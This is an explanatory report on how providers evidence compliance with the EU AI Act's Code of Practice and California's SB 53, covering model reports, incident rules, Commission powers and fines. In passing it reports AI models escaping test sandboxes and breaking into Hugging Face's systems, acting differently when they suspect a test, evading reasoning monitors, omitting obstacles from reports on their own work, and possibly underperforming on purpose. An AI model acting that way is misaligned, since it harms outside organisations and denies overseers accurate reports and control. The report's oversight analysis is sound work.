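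Anthropic's account of its biology exercise shows how much detail a card can give about a test. The exercise had 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days; the figure for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

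The baseline is the weak point because it wasn't measured with a comparison group working without the model. The 15 days are the graders' estimate, and the participants' answers are opinions. A Model Report would have to explain how the graders arrived at their figure and include at least five random samples, so that the AI Office could judge whether the submissions were worth 15 days of work.

thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the second biology threshold, but complains that the company should clarify what higher number would have crossed it. Without that number, a reader can see that the model has improved and can't see how close it is to the limit. Anthropic may have given the AI Office a clearer tier in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

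Anthropic also tested whether its models break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Measure 7.3 requires this comparison across versions, and the drop is too large to be chance. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, so part of the improvement may exist only in tests.

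Three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release. According to thezvi, METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. An outside result is useful only if the report states which version was tested, as the entries on versions and on evaluation results require.

OpenAI's card is more informative about what got worse. It discloses that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often left known obstacles out of reports on their own work, and that OpenAI adjusted their refusals after seeing weaker resistance to jailbreaks. In some tests, Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In a Model Report, that last finding belongs under the limits of the mitigations. It also belongs under the wider changes of Measure 7.5, because other companies rely on the same kind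 of monitoring. The AI Office would need to know how many tests showed the difference and how large it was.

thezvi also notes that scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly, and worries about deliberate underperformance. A newer model with a lower score deserves an explanation, and this is a case where the AI Office might ask for more than five transcripts.

These gaps do not show that either company broke the Code, because some of the missing details may appear elsewhere in the cards and others may be in the confidential Model Reports. A thorough public card also does not guarantee that the Model Report is thorough.

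Systematic comparisons of published documents with the Code have covered only parts of it. The Future of Life Institute compared developers' disclosures about elicitation with a single requirement of Appendix 3. GovAI's paper on model specifications provides a rubric that researchers could apply to published specifications in the same way. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's own account of how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such an account can help a reviewer find the right evidence, but the company decides what goes into it.

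### When a report goes out of date

A provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Measure 7.6 gives five examples:

- one of the conditions that the provider itself listed has come true
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed
- people use the model, or build it into products, in a materially different way
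- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new research has undermined the old tests or produced much better ones

The last two can make a report out of date even if the provider has changed nothing. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, other companies with similar agents had reason to check whether their own reports were still accurate.

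A model's evaluations and uses can also change within weeks of its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026), the company recorded on 22 September that it had revised some of its alignment evaluations and added results for the new versions. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such agents could well count as a material change in use, in which case OpenAI would need to update the confidential report as well as the public card.

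If the provider deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this. It must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming an update. The report must include a dated changelog that gives the reasons for the changes.

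Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A provider can skip this update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Models that count as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk are exempt too.

Frequent releases make the six-month rule less important than it looks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and version 5.2 followed about ten weeks later. A model replaced this quickly may no longer be among its company's most capable after six months. It may still have many users, though, and the five grounds for an earlier update continue to apply to it.

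The provider must also check the Framework itself at least every 12 months after placing the model on the market, or sooner if there are reasons to doubt it. Under Measure 1.3, the provider assesses whether its procedures still suit its models and will continue to for the next 12 months. It must also list every time it did not follow the Framework since the last check, and explain why. For a reviewer, this list may be among the most useful documents a provider produces, because a provider that reports honestly will usually have some departures to list.

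### Watching the model in use

A provider needs to monitor its model after release to find out whether its justification has failed. Measure 3.5 requires it to gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and to give outside evaluators access to the model. The measure's 11 example methods include user feedback, rewards for reporting bugs, searches of public forums and known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of the model's inputs and outputs. A provider that runs its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

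On 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained to the signatories' taskforce how analysing real use can support this monitoring and inform risk assessments. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that such information covers how people use a model and how it behaves in real applications. The trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, which dates the AI Office's account of the meeting to 3 August, describes this as a shift from a single test to continuous observation.

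The change was smaller than that description suggests. Signatories accepted a duty to monitor in 2025, and the Code lists usage analysis as one method they should take into account. CADE describes the AI Office's position more mildly, as a way for providers to find and manage risks after release. Still, a company that stores millions of conversations and analyses none of them will now find it harder to call its monitoring appropriate.

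Usage data are most valuable for checking assumptions. Suppose a provider assumed in its Model Report that 5% of use would involve agents working for hours without supervision, and six months later the figure is 40%. The provider's risk estimate is now based on an outdated assumption, even though no test score has changed.

Rare misuse is much harder to find in such data. Suppose a model handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious attempts at an intrusion. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 real attempts and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 is real. A report that gave only the 90% detection rate would make the monitoring sound much better than it is. The provider should also describe how it sorts the flags, how many people do this and how long it takes them.

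A provider that has published its model's parameters has to rely more on public forums, malware collections, incident reports and cooperation with companies that use the model.

### Reporting serious incidents

When a model directly or indirectly leads to serious harm, Commitment 9 requires an initial report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

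| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

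The Code sets these deadlines in calendar days, though it uses business days for Model Reports. Each deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, or was reasonably likely to have been. If an attack shuts down a power grid on 2 November and the provider finds signs of its model's involvement on 5 November, the initial report is due by 7 November.

A provider that doesn't look for incidents could remain unaware of them and never trigger the reporting deadlines. Measure 9.1 therefore requires it to follow police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. Early preparation also matters because, according to the Code's recitals, the relevant records are often dispersed and may be overwritten before anyone notices the harm.

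The initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, what the provider has done in response, and what it recommends. The provider can add its root cause analysis later, along with any patterns from monitoring, such as earlier near misses. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. The provider keeps the records for at least five years.

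Signatories recognise in the recitals that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the report can undermine the provider's case for keeping the model on the market. If the Model Report ruled out that a group without experts could use the model for a serious intrusion, and such a group then does so, the provider has to send the AI Office an incident report within five days and then a new justification for keeping it there.

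## Checking the evidence: the AI Office's powers and first requests

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from documents that the provider wrote. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to check those documents by demanding more information and testing the model. It can also require changes and impose fines. It sent its first demands for information three weeks after these powers began.

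### From a request to a recall

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and Mondaq summarise the main powers, which come from four articles of the Act:

| Article | What the Commission can do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documentation and any further information needed to show compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines |
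| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | Information under Article 91 is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk in the EU |
| 93 | Require corrective measures or mitigations; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Restrictions are for serious cases |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

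Article 91 covers more than the finished Model Report. Its phrase "any further information" could include test logs, discarded runs and notes on why a team changed its scoring.

According to the text of *Article 92* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission can test a model either because the provider's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. In either case, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. Before asking for access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.

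The panel has 60 members and first met shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. It opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, so an engineer who knows that a test was broken can now tell the regulator directly.

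### How deep the access can go

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the procedure. Access to a model may include its parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. This access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees.

With that access, the Commission's testers could retrain a model to remove its refusals or look for signs that it had recognised the provider's tests.

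The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logs of the testers' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. This keeps the provider from learning the test questions. But the provider might also rely on those logs to notice someone who has stolen the testers' access, so the two sides should agree on who will monitor that access instead.

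When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider their ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, few candidates would remain, since METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, both have agreements with OpenAI. The provider may object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

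### Proceedings and fines

The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, it can also keep a model off the market at that stage, based on a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act.

A provider that receives preliminary findings against it has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting annexes. The Code gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of an appropriate time for most model evaluations. Unless the Commission allows extra time, the provider will therefore have to defend itself mainly with evidence it already has.

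The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or after it ends if it was continuing. Each request for information restarts the five years, up to an overall limit of ten, not counting time in court. Providers therefore have good reason to keep even their incident records for ten years, although the Code requires only five.

The 3% ceiling on fines is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, while the €15 million ceiling is higher for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The same ceilings apply to breaking the rules, giving a misleading answer and obstructing an evaluation, so a provider that misleads the Commission about a minor breach could be fined much more than it would have been for the breach alone.

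Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) links the 7% ceiling on fines to the practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as social scoring. The ceiling does not apply to the duties of model providers, although some press reports give it. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, for instance, mentions fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

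### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Boursorama dates that post to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

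One set of requests concerned safety and security, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It covered three topics:

- security: how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, including whether the models run in environments they can't break out of
- outside evaluation: how providers have used external experts to test their models
- monitoring: how providers watch their models once they are on the market

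The other set of requests, on copyright, went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. The Commission asked them to provide those summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Borak gives that figure for both sets of requests combined, while Mondaq gives it for the copyright set alone, so it is unclear how many companies received the safety questions. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. In October, Virkkunen told dpa (2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

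The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider because a company need not answer a simple request under the separate rules for AI systems. But a model provider that ignores a request under Article 91 risks a fine, as Mondaq explains.

The question about outside evaluation also shows that the Commission considers such testing compulsory. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen calls the use of external experts for very capable models an obligation under the AI Act. The Commission is likely to disagree with a provider that relies on the looser wording of recital 114 and tests only in-house.

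### When a model leaves the test environment

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and broke into outside organisations' systems. These incidents matter for providers' security claims because a provider that says it isolates its models must show that the isolation holds against the models themselves, including on any testing partner's systems.

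Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Commission followed up on Friday 6 November with more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and which models were involved. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October, so there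 may have been more than one round.

Virkkunen told reporters she was asking again because the Commission had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is worrying for anyone who relies on incident reports. A provider's evidence should therefore include how it would detect an escape.

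By 9 November, the companies had answered the August questions. Only KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that further replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position two days later. Neither the Commission nor the companies had made the replies public.

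The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover models under test. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official partly agrees. The official says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but argues that the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

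That argument has a weakness, because a duty that begins when a model escapes comes too late to require the provider to contain it. The Commission's better argument is that Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Bloomberg's sources similarly say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and a court might still have to decide whether an unreleased model is one.

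OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the Code, which requires them to find the risks acceptable before they proceed with development as well as release. That commitment does not extend the Act, but having made it, either company would find it awkward to argue that it had no duty to manage those risks.

### Answering with or without the Code

The Commission has the same powers over a provider that has signed the Code and one that has not. Their positions when a request arrives are quite different, though:

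| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office already has | The Framework, Model Reports and any incident reports | The notification that the model crossed the threshold, any incident reports and earlier replies |
| What it judges the answer against | The Code's measures | The provider's own methods, which the Commission must also find adequate |
| The provider's first task | Find the evidence behind what it has already stated | Explain its methods and how they meet Articles 53 and 55 |
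| The main danger | The answer contradicts the Framework or a Model Report | The AI Office accepts the test results but not the standard behind them |

Signing also exposes a company to criticism that non-signatories can avoid. A signatory that gave no outside evaluator free access after release broke a specific promise, while a non-signatory could argue that it achieved the same aim in another way. However, Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code of practice into account when it sets a fine.

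According to Mätzler, the requests show that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Code is therefore in practice the standard even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory could prepare for a request by listing the Code's measures, stating what it does instead of each one and explaining why that is enough. It should do this before a request arrives, since the deadline may be short.

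### What the AI Office cannot easily check

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but after four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, the Commission could not say whether it would get access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

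Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic did offer ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. It also quotes Virkkunen, who responded to the wider problem by saying that from August, requests for information and "where necessary, access to models will become mandatory".

This is true of models on the market. But if the lawyers are right about research and testing, the Commission can't demand access to a model before its developer releases it, when a test could do the most good.

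Staff numbers also limit the AI Office. According to that article's title, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Apollo Research had a six-person team at OpenAI, and sending teams of that size to four companies would take 24 of those 40 people. The AI Office can hire some outside help, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance with AI safety, including evaluating agents.

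The Commission also needs a secure place to run tests. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen promised a secure platform for testing AI by the end of 2026. Its stated purpose is to learn how to use models safely in cybersecurity, which is only part of what the AI Office has to check. Any site holding a frontier model's parameters should be about as hard to break into as the provider's own systems, or it becomes the easier target. When a journalist asked in May how the Commission would secure its access, its spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details.

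More access would not resolve Martino Lena's criticism that the AI Office enforces the rules against definitions that the companies largely set themselves. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI treated the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as intended, as the main safeguard. The AI Office could measure how much harder monitoring has become, but it could not determine by measurement how much is too much. Under Article 91, it can at least ask OpenAI to defend the choice, and its November question about monitoring suggests it has started to.

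In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain make the related complaint that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They argue that the EU should be able to verify providers' figures for computing power and their evaluation results. This is the more practical demand, because a team with enough access and computing power can repeat an evaluation without first agreeing on what "safe" means.

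The Commission responds to such doubts by saying that enforcement has only begun. Virkkunen said in November that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations can follow. Enforcement may also have political consequences. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that in July 2025 more than 45 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year delay to the rules. They called the guidelines unclear and objected that the Code goes beyond the law, while other critics warned of high costs and complex paperwork. The Commission refused any pause. For a provider that keeps good records, most of the cost comes from running the tests, and answering a request should add relatively little.

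Confidentiality is a stronger objection, because the Commission can ask for source code and parameters as well as reports. The Commission's procedural regulation forbids it to disclose business secrets, with narrow exceptions, and binds its experts to secrecy. If the Commission investigates another company, normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file. But if the Commission asks a provider to identify its secrets and justify its confidentiality claims, and the provider fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It is much easier to mark sensitive passages while writing a document than to search thousands of pages for them against a deadline.

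### Questions for an evidence file

A reviewer at the AI Office, or inside the company before a launch, could start with these:

- What result would prove the claim false, and which version of the model, tools and users does it cover?
- Does the test measure a step on the way to the harm in the risk scenario?
- Did the testers use a version without refusals, give it the tools an attacker would have, and investigate its failures?
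- What did they do to find out whether the model recognised the test?
- Is the upper limit of the result below the risk tier, or only the score itself?
- How much of the case depends on mitigations, and did people as skilled as the expected attackers test them all together?
- What access did outside evaluators have, and could the provider change or withhold their report?
- Who chose the tier and the safety margin, and had they already seen the results?
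- Which runs, versions or incidents are missing from the file?
- What would make the provider withdraw the claim, and who is watching for it?

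## Using the same evidence under California's SB 53

The largest American developers are also subject to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. They can reuse much of their EU evidence in California, but they have to use it to prove different things. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. A California Assembly committee called the new bill's approach "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

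### Which models and harms count

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10²⁵ (DLA Piper, 2025). A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU but falls outside SB 53. The developer's location probably matters little. In *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the law is not explicitly limited to companies based in California, and expects the state to apply it to any company selling AI products there.

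The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue falls below this threshold. It must still publish a basic report on each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the statute's fines apply only to large developers.

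SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
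- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

Much of the evidence that a signatory gathers for the EU concerns harms outside this definition. Its list omits manipulation and cyberattacks that a person directs. The single-incident rule excludes more. In the scenario for the invented Model X, each successful attack causes €200,000 of damage, so 5,000 attacks would cause €1 billion in damage, but no single attack would come near the limit.

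### What developers must publish and report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks from using models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this allows a developer to relax a threshold, release a model and explain the change almost a month later.

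The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

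Some information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Developers also report "critical safety incidents" to this office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. AGORA's copy of the statute lists four kinds of incident:

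- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially higher catastrophic risk

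Under the Code, a signatory must report the theft of a model's parameters whether or not anyone gets hurt.

SB 53 also forbids developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the term "covered employees" includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who discovers a broken test while building a product might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations of SB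 53.

### What would prove a breach

SB 53 differs from the Code mainly in that it sets no standard for how good an evaluation must be. A large developer must publish what it does, follow its own framework and not make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance. The statute does not specify how many exercises a test needs, how hard testers must try to bring out the model's abilities or how much risk is too much.

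According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, California's legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require hiring an outside evaluator but removed the requirement from the final text, and New York's legislators also removed such a requirement from their similar RAISE Act.

Suppose a developer gives its model five easy hacking exercises and no tools, and the model fails all five. In the EU, the test itself is evidence against the developer. An expert can point out that the model had no tools and that five failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 45%. The developer may have fallen short of the Code even if it described everything honestly. The Code is not law, so to impose a fine, the Commission would need to show that the developer breached the Act and acted intentionally or negligently.

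In California, the same test is lawful if the framework promised nothing better and the developer described it fairly. To prove a breach, the Attorney General usually needs a mismatch between what the company promised or stated and what it did. For example:

- the framework promises that cyber tests will finish before release, and the logs show that they finished a week after it
- the transparency report describes the testing as thorough, and internal messages show that the team knew its tools kept crashing
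- an incident log records a discovery on 1 March, and the state received the report on 1 April

A missing document is the easiest breach to prove, because anyone can check the company's website. It is harder to prove that a misleading statement is a breach, since the law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises 240 exercises and runs 200 has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and runs five may not have. A vague Framework would itself fall short of the Code, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers and justify them.

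| | EU (the Act and the Code) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Four specified risks, plus any other systemic risks the signatory identifies | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control, above 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage in one incident |
| Quality of tests | At least state of the art, with rules on rigour and elicitation | No standard beyond the developer's own framework |
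| Outside evaluators | Required for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Optional; a large developer must disclose how far they were involved |
| Acceptance decision | Tiers, a safety margin and a justification; the provider may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The developer describes how it reviews its assessments and mitigations before release; no rule on the outcome |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The framework and a transparency report, with redactions |
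| What the regulator sees | The Framework, the Model Report and whatever else it requests | The public documents, incident reports and summaries on internal use |
| Incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people |
| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

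A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, but they alone are unlikely to change such a company's plans.

### One cyber result under both laws

Suppose that three weeks before a release, a large developer tests a model without its safeguards. The model takes over 12 of 40 simulated company networks without human help, while its predecessor took over three. In both its EU Framework and its California framework, the developer has set a cyber threshold of 25% and promised account checks and filters for any model that reaches it. The model's score is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%.

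In the EU, the developer has to treat the tier as reached. It must show that the account checks and filters withstand attackers as skilled as those in its risk scenario. Unless an exception applies, it must also have an independent evaluator test the model for cyber risk. It then adds a safety margin and can release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. In that case, the Model Report must contain both scores, any other relevant runs, the method and at least five random samples.

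In California, the developer must apply the account checks and filters because it promised to. It doesn't have to show that they work unless its framework also promises that. By release day, it publishes a summary of the assessment and its result, and discloses what role, if any, outside evaluators played. It could write that the model reached the cyber threshold and that the developer applied the required safeguards, without giving either score. If it wrote instead that the model's cyber abilities had not meaningfully changed, the rise from three networks to 12 would be strong evidence that the statement was misleading.

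The developer chose this test as its threshold for catastrophic risk. It would therefore have difficulty arguing that the result can be left out of the report because breaking into company networks has little to do with a billion-dollar incident.

Suppose that a month after release the developer fixes a bug in the test, and the model takes control of 20 of the 40 networks. The EU justification relied on the earlier, lower score, so the developer probably has to update the Model Report. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model and does not expressly require the developer to correct an old one. Leaving the old result online would still be risky, because the developer now knows it is wrong.

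### The first year

Some developers, such as Anthropic, have both a voluntary safety policy and a framework written for regulators, so it is less clear which promises SB 53 enforces. The statute defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a voluntary policy is part of the framework, and the company could reply that only the document it published to comply with the law counts. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 whichever document it appears in.

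The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models exposed a larger gap. It did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law's list of incidents helps explain why. No one died or was injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. Only the fourth category, deceiving the developer, could plausibly apply, and it requires proof that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

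In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor such models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not agents that take over only the developer's own systems.

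California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson denied stonewalling and said the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

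SB 53 is meant to punish misleading statements and broken policies, but California's two claims against OpenAI are for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum. But the older laws allow more than fines, the only penalty SB 53 provides. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, as the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) explains. Unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices generally, so a breach of another statute can support a claim under it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

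California has begun to set up ways to check what developers publish. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems and models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence. AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said industry can't be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that only Illinois, through SB 315, requires AI labs to undergo independent audits.

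The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. By the same date, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer.

### Federal attempts to override state law

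SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that does so. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and later attempts to block such laws have come mostly from the executive branch.

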